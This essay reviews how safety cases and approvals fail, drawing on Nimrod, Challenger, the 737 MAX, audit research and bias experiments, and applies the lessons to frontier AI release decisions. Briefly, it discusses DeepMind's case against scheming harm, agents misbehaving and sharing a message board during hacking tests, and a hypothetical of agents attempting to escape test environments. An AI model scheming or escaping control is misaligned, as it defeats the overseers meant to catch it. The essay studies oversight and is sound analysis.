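His account of the pressure is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish. People who believe an aircraft is safe may skim a report about it even when they have plenty of time. The pressure better explains why nobody further up noticed, since the cuts had removed some of the people whose job was to check.

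### Challenger and the temperature of a seal

Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers told managers who could have acted about their doubts, whereas the doubts about the Nimrod lay in unread reports. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. They were worried that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the joints of each booster, and make them slow to seal a gap. The engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F the next morning. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, so Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below that temperature.

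Managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to the Online Ethics Center, the engineers had persuaded Lund to oppose the launch, but he reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management. Thiokol then sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and its crew of seven died.

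The engineers had better evidence than they presented. They mainly discussed the flights on which the seals had been damaged, and one of those was at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission under William Rogers later added the flights with no damage to the comparison.

| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
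| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the commission could choose where to divide the flights after seeing the results. But even without a trend, launching at 29°F required strong evidence that the boosters were safe, and the flight record didn't provide it because no boosters had flown at anything close to that temperature.

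Engineers told the commission that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove it safe. Thiokol's evidence was too weak either to prove that the seals would fail or to justify relying on them, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. For an AI model, a precautionary designation decides in advance which side that is.

Confidence in the whole shuttle also differed by rank. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident did not show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79%. NASA lost one more shuttle over the following 25 years, bringing the total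 to two losses in 135 flights, a slightly higher rate than the engineers had estimated.

### Two explanations of the same launch

In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the Rogers Commission put most of the blame on poor communication and management. It found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed position. The commission thought these officials would almost certainly have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also found that, over a period of years, NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk, while NASA played the problem down in briefings to managers.

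*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, notes that the dominant interpretation of the Challenger accident has been that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, about the danger and kept it from people who would have acted.

Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She began by looking for managers who had broken rules to keep to the launch schedule, but found that they had largely followed the rules. The joint's designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it and concluded that the seal had enough margin to tolerate it. Later flights returned with more damage, and each time staff studied it, recorded it and approved the next flight through the normal reviews. Staff came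 to expect damage that the designers had not, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

The two accounts disagree most over the waivers. In 1985, after serious damage on one flight, Marshall placed a formal launch constraint because of the joint, and its project manager then waived it before every flight. The commission thought managers had bypassed a safeguard, while Vaughan saw a waiver as a legitimate procedure that required a documented technical reason.

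Both accounts can be partly right. Managers at Marshall did not tell their superiors about the teleconference, and Vaughan argued that the rules did not require them to. This explains how the warning could fail to reach their superiors without anyone hiding it, but it does not make the decision sound. The commission's account does not explain why the engineers had supported earlier flights with damaged seals.

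The right remedy depends on the cause. If managers suppress warnings, an organisation can protect the people who give them and provide more ways to reach senior leaders. Those measures would do little about a standard that shifts gradually with everyone's agreement. To address that, the organisation has to write down in advance what result would make it stop, and later check whether it changed that limit after seeing the result. Anthropic's move from automated tests to staff surveys deserves this kind of scrutiny, although the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had never treated a high score as proof of danger.

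### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Vaughan describes NASA's reviewers as sincere people who had grown used to the problem. Some reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX had a more direct conflict of interest. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

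The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees are called *authorised representatives*, and they are supposed to represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets its rules. They know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, but if they tell the regulator about a problem, they may delay a product on which their employer's profits depend.

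A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some authorised representatives knew about the test, but the staff found no sign that they had told the FAA. More than two years before the first crash, another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, which did not reach the FAA.

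Boeing had surveyed its representatives in 2016, during the certification. The committee's staff reported that 39% of those who answered perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is unusually good evidence of pressure because Boeing collected it before the crashes. The survey does not show that pressure changed the decision about MCAS, since it covered representatives who worked on many systems. The people who kept quiet about the ten-second test may have felt no pressure and thought ordinary pilots would do better.

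Much of the safety assessment depended on one assumption, about pilots, just as DeepMind's depended on its premise about workplace oversight. Boeing could treat an MCAS failure as manageable only if the crew recognised it quickly. Because its engineers assumed the crew would, they saw less need for a second sensor. The company also persuaded the FAA that pilots did not need to read about MCAS in their manuals. Both choices made it less likely that the crew would respond quickly.

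After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software because it expected pilots who had been warned to cope for a short period. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The agency's decision looks more like accepting a risk than underestimating it. But passengers did not learn of the estimate until after the second crash, so they did not know what risk the agency had accepted for them.

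### Does asking for proof of safety cause the problem?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage people to overlook danger. She studied them after advising the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them as a solution for offshore drilling. Leveson (2016) set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. The most debated is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and explain away evidence against it. Leveson argues that a safety case gives its authors a conclusion to support, and almost any system offers enough favourable evidence to fill a document, so even conscientious authors will collect reassuring tests and stop looking.

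Leveson's alternative is to have engineers analyse how a system could cause harm and follow set procedures. In *NYTimes*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because nobody has to choose which information to give the regulator.

That claim is too strong, because a procedure can require a test but somebody still has to interpret the result. The crew of Deepwater Horizon ran a pressure check and then explained away the bad result. Neither Challenger nor the 737 MAX depended on a safety case in the British sense. NASA approved launches through formal reviews, and the FAA mainly checks whether a design complies with detailed rules. Under both systems, people still reached a safety conclusion that the evidence did not support. These accidents do not show which method fails more often, but they make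 it unlikely that abolishing safety cases would solve the problem.

This objection does not refute Leveson's narrower claim that arguing for safety makes the bias worse. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, and they want critics to ask the same questions about other safety methods. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts much of the criticism of current practice and proposes that safety case authors also examine why a system may be unsafe.

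An accident inquiry is poorly suited to settling this dispute because the investigator sees only a case where the question was asked one way. An experiment could give two groups the same evidence, ask one to show that the system is safe and the other to look for ways it could fail, and compare how many hazards each group missed.

### What Haddon-Cave wanted to change

Haddon-Cave shared many of Leveson's complaints about safety cases but still supported their use. In his 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" when used properly, but warned that they can become a "comfort blanket". His review found that a bad safety case wasted the best opportunity to prevent the Nimrod accident. Some readers have taken the review as a verdict against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, describes their use as a major contributor to the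 accident.

He recommended several changes:

- calling them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk rather than assume safety
- having the armed services or their regulator write them, instead of paying the manufacturer or consultants
- giving a major role to the people who fly and repair the aircraft
- keeping them short, readable and in proportion to the danger.

He also endorsed a suggestion by John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York. They wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to state where more work is needed. On the Nimrod, this would have put the open hazards in the conclusion, where anyone who read only the summary would have seen them.

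The government accepted nearly all of his recommendations. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* records that a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010. The authority's safety case manual, *MASSC*, still teaches how to build structured safety arguments and uses the Nimrod as an example of the pitfalls. It also still calls these arguments safety cases, so the new name did not replace the old one.

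It is harder to establish whether the reforms made approvals more honest. Aerossurance notes that in 2016 the RAF effectively grounded its six Sentry surveillance aircraft after a routine inspection found serious electrical problems. Reformers would hope to see the RAF stop before anyone died, as it did here, but one decision cannot show that the reforms caused it. The poor wiring had also built up when the new regulator was already in place.

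### Hindsight, and the accidents that never happened

An investigator who knows that a duct caused a fire is likely to read earlier references to ducts as warnings. In 2004 the ministry's team had a long list of hazards, and H73 was only one of those left open. Haddon-Cave's claim that a good safety case would have saved XV230 is plausible, because BAE had already identified the hazard and needed only to assess it properly. But it is a judgement about events that did not happen, as is the Rogers Commission's belief that senior officials would have delayed Challenger's launch if they had known more.

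Other findings depend much less on the outcome. QinetiQ had not read the reports when it signed, which would have been just as wrong if XV230 had flown safely until retirement. The open hazards, Thiokol's written recommendation and Boeing's survey also existed before the accidents. These findings are the strongest evidence that people approved safety conclusions that went beyond what they knew.

Investigators with the same facts can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The coroner at the Nimrod inquest recommended grounding the remaining aircraft until the RAF made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal standard, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and he rejected the coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety".

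All three investigations began with a disaster, so they cannot show how often weak approvals lead to one. Suppose that an air force has 100 safety cases, that signatories failed to read 60 of them, and that one aircraft crashes for reasons unrelated to paperwork. There is a 60% chance that investigators will find that its safety case went unread, and this will look like the cause. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, most of which concerned equipment that had not crashed. His finding weakens the link between bad safety cases and accidents. It also suggests that the endorsement of the Nimrod's safety case was not an isolated failure, although he did not draw a random sample.

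### How AI companies compare

AI companies share several of these conditions. Warnings can fail to reach the people who make decisions, as happened before the Challenger accident and at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also argue from a good track record, as Anthropic did in its alignment argument for Claude Opus 5. The Nimrod's record covered 30 years, whereas an AI model is usually in public use for only months before a successor replaces it.

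The conflict of interest resembles Boeing's, but no US equivalent of the FAA certifies AI models before release. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to an outside body, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advise their own chief executive. The embedded assessors can examine some claims but cannot refuse a licence.

AI companies also have some advantages over the RAF and NASA. Testers can run the same model thousands of times at little cost, whereas NASA had 24 flights. A company can often withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, although this cannot undo an attack or recover a model that somebody has copied. AI companies also mostly write their own safety cases, which meets Haddon-Cave's demand that organisations not outsource their thinking.

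They may find his other demands harder. Anthropic expects a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages, so an executive is more likely to sign a summary. The closest equivalents to the Nimrod's crews and mechanics are the on-call engineers who watch agents misbehave during ordinary work. If OpenAI had asked them to help write a safety case before it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, the case would probably have included the agents' message board.

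## Interviews, surveys and field studies of safety assurance work

Accident investigators start from a disaster, so they cannot tell how often people approve weak safety cases in ordinary work. Other researchers have studied everyday assurance by watching safety staff, interviewing them, or counting what their audits find. They have studied building sites and hospitals more than AI companies, and most of their samples are small.

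### What safety audits find and fix

A safety auditor checks, usually against a list of requirements, whether an organisation controls its hazards. When something is wrong, the auditor asks for a corrective action, such as fitting a guard to a machine or adding a missing signature to a form. Ben Hutchinson, a safety researcher, asks whether auditors examine hazardous daily work or are "mostly rustling paperwork". With Dekker and Rae, he answers in the subtitle of *Audit masquerade* (2024) that audits "provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems".

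Corrective actions are worth studying because they show what people did in response to an audit, but they are an imperfect measure of its effects. A site manager may fix a hazard while the auditor is watching, so it never reaches the list of corrective actions. An action that only changes a written procedure can also change how people do dangerous work.

*Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes two building projects where the client audited twelve activities, using checklists of the measures that should prevent a fatal accident. Of the 144 items that applied, 44 were unsatisfactory. Forty of these had inadequate documentation, and the other four had physical faults that the auditors could see.

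The auditors calculated a "barrier index", the share of items that passed, of 69%. Completing only the 40 documents would have raised the index to 97%, while correcting only the four physical faults would have raised it to 72%, so a manager who wanted a better score would start with the paperwork. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) lists this pursuit of the score among the ways safety audits fail, along with paperwork produced for the auditor's benefit, confused criteria, too little involvement of workers, and auditors who lack independence or skill. It concludes that safety auditing has become a ritual, as Michael Power had argued of audits in general.

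The construction figures do not prove that the auditors ignored danger. Their checklists relied on documents wherever observation and interviews could not show whether a measure was adequate, so the auditors were bound to find many faults in the paperwork. A missing inspection record may also mean that nobody inspected the crane. Two projects are too few to show what share of faults in other audits would concern paperwork.

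Hospital staff who review incidents also often respond with procedures and training. *Experience feedback committees* covers 206 corrective actions chosen by committees in hospital departments. About a third were changes to how a department organised its work, 30% were new or revised procedures, 22% were staff training, and 8% were improvements to a device. Only 26% had a deadline. The figures don't show which actions were carried out, and a better procedure may prevent more harm than a better device.

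In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) observe that researchers have seldom studied how well audits perform. They used accident reports to find out what investigators mean by poor auditing, so their evidence again comes only from cases that ended in accidents. AI companies could supply better data. Someone with successive drafts of a safety case could count how many of the reviewers' comments led to changes in the model, its safeguards or the stated confidence, and how many changed only the wording.

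### Safety work and the safety of work

Organisations may have good reasons to keep up safety activities that change little. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines *safety work* as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate because a dangerous workplace can go years without a serious accident, so organisations offer evidence of their safety work instead.

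Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, although it may also prevent injuries. It helps people make sense of an uncertain danger and persuades outsiders that the organisation is doing enough. Without persuading them, the organisation could not carry on its main business. On this view, an AI company would need a safety review in order to release products even if the review never found a fault. This becomes a problem when an executive treats the fact that a review took place as evidence that the model is safe.

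This is a theory, and its categories are open to dispute. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, sets out the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish:

- social: affirming that the organisation values safety
- demonstrated: proving safety to outsiders
- administrative: setting and following rules
- physical: changing the conditions in which people work.

According to the post, this scheme builds in assumptions about what safety is, whereas safety really consists in helping people tackle risk. That is a fair criticism of the definitions, but it does not settle whether organisations substitute evidence of activity for evidence of safety.

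Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals at work, which can reveal habits that people might not report in a questionnaire. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and found it hard to change physical conditions within their organisations. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority.

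Two of the three researchers had also developed the theory, so they may have been quick to notice what it predicts. They studied general safety staff, not engineers who write safety cases for a particular system. But their finding about line managers is relevant to AI companies where safety staff advise and a business executive decides. It suggests checking how often executives follow the advice before assuming that it constrains them.

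Workplace inspectors often regulate management systems and risk arrangements in the hope of making frontline work safer. In a talk to inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*) asked what evidence the inspectors had that this works. The same question applies to California's SB 53, because it regulates AI developers' frameworks rather than the level of risk.

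### Do safety cases improve decisions?

A safety case ought to expose weak reasoning better than an audit does, because the reasoning has to be written down. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published arguments from air traffic management and nuclear waste disposal, and found faulty reasoning that included hasty generalisations and the omission of key evidence. They drew up a guide to fallacies for engineers with no training in logic.

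Three published arguments are not enough to establish how common such errors are, and organisations may take more care over an argument they intend to publish. Readers can also disagree about whether a sentence is fallacious or merely brief. Greenwell and colleagues studied only the documents, so they could not tell whether the people who approved them had noticed the gaps and obtained better evidence elsewhere.

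NASA sponsored a broader investigation by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases with Applications to Aviation* (2015) covers how people build and judge assurance cases, a wider category that includes safety cases. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), they surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners to examine whether the method is effective. They organised the results under seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. The 2017 report is a useful summary of the arguments, but people who build assurance cases for a living are likely to think well of them, and so few interviews cannot measure an effect on decisions.

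Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed practice in six British industries. They suggested that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to a regulator that they are acceptably safe. This is close to what Haddon-Cave wanted after the Nimrod accident. They also took seriously the criticism that safety cases can encourage box-ticking, and worried about this more in healthcare because its safety management is less mature. Such a review can compare what industries require and how their practices developed, but it cannot isolate the effect of the safety case because the industries differ in so many other ways.

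Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards*, surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries about how they assess evidence. Respondents frequently used checklists and expert judgement, and mostly checked by hand whether the evidence was complete. A checklist can establish that a test report exists, but an expert has to judge whether the test was good enough, and the survey did not test whether two experts given the same report would agree. Respondents were also describing their own habits, and may be less careful under deadline pressure than their answers suggest.

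There is very little controlled evidence comparing teams that write safety cases with similar teams that do not. Defenders of safety cases rely instead on practitioners' experience, regulators' long use of them, and the plausible claim that reviewers find gaps more easily in an explicit argument. Some also point to the safety records of industries that adopted the method, but those industries changed their equipment, training and inspections over the same years. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case modestly supports the claim about reviewers. The reviewers could challenge the premise about human employees because DeepMind had written it down.

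### A customer tries to use DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers must understand a safety case's argument to find gaps in it, and companies can now have AI write much of the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a coherent document no longer shows that anybody has understood it. They also think pressure to move faster reduces scrutiny. They propose requiring the person who signs to argue in writing that they understand enough to decide.

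That person has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to reason about each of these from the evidence, explain it in their own words, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. Where they rely on someone else's understanding, they have to say so and justify that trust. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

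In the example of the coding agent that passed 300 file-deletion tests, an executive may not need to know how the logging software stores its records, but should be able to say whether the tests would still count after the agent gains a second program for deleting files. Barrett and colleagues propose checking for such gaps in understanding by, for example, asking the executive to defend the safety case without automated help, or to find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written.

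They tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share factories and laboratories with people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, played the roles of safety experts and decision-maker over 12 weeks. They began with DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm through scheming, and asked whether a customer could build on that argument.

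| | DeepMind's safety case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Use inside Google | Use in RobotCorp's own software development |
| Harm ruled out | "Severe" harm, which the outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion | Physical harm to workers, and losses of $10 million or more from faulty code |
| Oversight | Assumed to exist at Google | RobotCorp had to design its own |

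These mismatches, along with unresolved defeaters that DeepMind and the outside reviewers had identified, limited how far RobotCorp could rely on DeepMind's case. The team kept the inability argument as a supporting part of RobotCorp's own safety case, but planned to remove it from a later version. Barrett and colleagues also thought DeepMind had mislabelled its argument. If a model is safe partly because Google monitors it, the argument concerns control as well as inability, and the customer receives the model without Google's oversight. They want AI developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on and that state their conditions of use, as suppliers of safety-critical parts do in the car and railway industries.

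The team then narrowed the plan from general use of the model to a coding agent for product developers, and added monitoring and ways to withdraw harmful code. When it compared its work with British guidance on employees who turn against their employer, it noticed that it had not considered an agent that manipulates staff, or one that helps a malicious employee. It listed 18 defeaters, of which 17 remained unresolved. Eleven of the 18 concerned the inability argument taken from DeepMind. One objection was that nobody had derived the safety case's target of 1 in 10,000.

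The team eventually changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to approve the agent for use to whether to invest in more controls and evidence, leaving deployment for later. The team gave up the conclusion its evidence could not support, which is the opposite of endorsing a safety case beyond the evidence.

The team's task was also much easier than a real company's would be, because no revenue, launch date or career depended on the answer. Barrett and Bloomfield had worked on the critical review of DeepMind's case, so the team knew its weaknesses from the start. No second team used an ordinary safety case for comparison, and the people running the trial were testing their own method. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never gave them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests would catch an executive who had read only the summary.

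Preparing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their own understanding, although they had worked on the analysis themselves. An executive further from the work would probably have more gaps. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of those three handovers independently had a 10% chance of losing a serious doubt, the doubt would reach the chief executive with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

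### Interviews with staff at technology companies

Researchers who interview technology workers have mostly studied responsible-AI staff, who deal with problems such as discrimination and privacy. These staff do different work from people who test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but both groups face similar difficulty in raising concerns about a product that colleagues want to launch.

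For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 companies. Efforts to make AI systems fairer were often ad hoc and depended on individual advocates. The practitioners thought a checklist could give those advocates more standing by making their concerns part of the normal process. A checklist could therefore help a worried employee get a hearing, even if other staff treat it as a formality.

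Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and found that companies often acted only in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. OpenAI was more willing to stop work after the Hugging Face incident, which fits this pattern, although the company had also learned more about the danger by then.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to explaining how a concern gets lost before a release. It draws on interviews with staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Their colleagues worked towards measurable targets, but their own concerns were hard to express in numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on in their work. People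 who raised a problem took a personal risk.

The difficulty of quantifying safety concerns may affect what a company accepts as enough evidence. For example, OpenAI gave user ratings more weight than testers' unease about the GPT-4o update. Ali and colleagues' interviews suggest that this happens at other companies too, though they cannot show how often a measurable benefit outweighs a vague but correct warning.

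Even engineers with valuable skills may be unable to stop something they object to. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners' concerns ranged from simple bugs to the purpose of their whole industry. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what they could do about these concerns. People with strong concerns may have been more willing to take part, and the researchers heard the employees' side of each dispute. A manager who overruled an employee might have had evidence the employee never saw.

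All four studies predate the release procedures that the leading AI companies now use, and they cover many kinds of employer. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of release decisions at frontier AI companies, or to have followed a sample of them from the first draft of the safety argument to sign-off, including those in which the company held a model back. Lee and colleagues studied how people construct safety cases for AI, but they analysed published papers, which do not show how an executive read a safety case. Anthropic surveyed its staff about what a model could do, not about whether they felt able to object to its release.

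Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised representatives is a better model, because it asked the people who approved designs whether they felt under pressure. An outside researcher could ask reviewers at an AI company the same question in an anonymous survey. The researcher could also ask each reviewer, before sign-off, how likely the safety conclusion was to be wrong, and compare the answers with the confidence stated in the final document. After a launch has gone well, reviewers may no longer remember how unsure they were.

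## Experiments on judgement under incentives

Interviews and field studies can show that a reviewer was under pressure and that the review was lenient, but something else may explain both. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so that a difference between the groups' judgements comes from either the condition or chance. In the most relevant experiments, participants argued about politics, valued companies, divided a few dollars or measured pollution. None of these experiments involved safety cases, and their results are only indirect evidence about an executive's decision to release an AI model.

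### Arguing for a conclusion

Leveson objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will come to believe it. Researchers can test this at debating tournaments, because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before they spoke, with prizes for accuracy.

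In a debate on free movement within the EU, for example, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of open borders. They also estimated the chance that supporters of the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Finally, they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

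Before anyone knew the motions, the debaters who would support them and those who would oppose them held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, supporters of a motion rated factual claims that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Donations barely differed between the two groups. The debaters' own politics had a smaller effect on their factual beliefs, of 4.6 points.

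An hour of debate did not clearly narrow either gap, although debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards. At the two online tournaments, when the qualifying rounds ended the next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its post-debate size. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation, because debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and then did not allow for that imbalance. Speakers whose beliefs happened to match their side also scored higher, so an organisation that rewards persuasive safety cases may promote the people who most believe them.

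The factual beliefs of the tournament judges, who argued for neither side, fell about midway between those of the two groups, so each group had shifted by about 3.5 points. If a neutral reader put the chance that a model is unsafe at 6.5%, a shift of that size would lower the estimate to 3%, less than half its original value. This is only an illustration, because the debaters' answers averaged close to 50%, and people may move less when they start near zero. A safety team also works for months instead of 15 minutes, which gives it more time to persuade itself but also far more evidence that might prevent it from doing so.

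The same effect should apply to an employee whose job is to write a dissent, as OpenAI's guidelines require. They will probably come to see the model as more dangerous than a neutral reader would. The dissent is still useful because it contains arguments that the people who wrote the safety case had no reason to look for. But neither writer is well placed to judge between the two documents, nor is an executive who helped write the safety case.

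### Working for one side

Reviewers often work for the company that makes the product, though they do not usually have to argue for it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the others.

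That difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation, and it came from a few words of instruction, with no money at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". The statistical evidence is moderate, since a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in 27 if the role had no effect. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant.

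Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with 112 paid volunteers each, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company called E-Settle, which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. The advisers first reported to their clients. They then gave an estimate that only the researchers would see, and earned a $3 bonus if it fell within $3 million of the professors' figure.

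| Average private estimate | Buyers' advisers | Sellers' advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment varying the advisers' pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Experiment varying how well they knew the client | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

These estimates could not help the clients, and the advisers had a reason to be accurate, so they probably believed what they wrote. They realised that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, buyers' advisers thought that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the other experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

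In the experiment on pay, some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of the client's result, and others the chance of more business from the client. Private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to one side influenced private beliefs more than money did. Their data are too limited to support this, because the 56 advisers were split between two roles and three kinds of pay, with only about nine in each combination, too few to detect a moderate effect. The data better support the finding that advisers on a flat fee were still biased. An unpaid assessor such as METR may therefore lean towards a company it depends on for access.

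Advisers who hoped for more business endorsed their client's public valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other advisers. This made them look the most critical, but two-thirds of the changes they proposed would have made the figure even more favourable to the client. Someone who counts a reviewer's comments on a safety case should therefore also check how many of them would reduce what the company claims.

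Companies often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a review of research on disclosure, describes an experiment by Cain and colleagues (2005) in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guess was higher gave inflated estimates. Cain and colleagues found that disclosing this conflict could make the problem worse.

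### Lucky escapes

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers learn little from near misses, in which luck averted a failure, because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. The experiments included participants from NASA. In one experiment, according to the paper's supplement, everyone read data about failures, but only one group also read about near misses. People who knew about near misses tended to make the riskier choice.

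It is debatable whether people are wrong to feel safer after getting through a dangerous activity unharmed. If nobody knows how dangerous the activity is, getting through it unharmed is some evidence of safety. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate. People are wrong to feel safer when the calculated risk has not fallen.

Suppose staff believe that AI agents try to escape from a test environment in 1 run out of 1,000, and that 10% of attempts succeed. They therefore expect one escape in 10,000 runs. Then they learn that agents tried to escape in 5 of the last 100 runs and failed every time. The five failures might reasonably lower the estimated success rate from 10% to 7%. But if agents now try to escape in 5% of runs, the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs is 35, which is 35 times as many as before. A manager who counts only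 escapes sees none in the 100 runs and feels reassured despite the higher risk.

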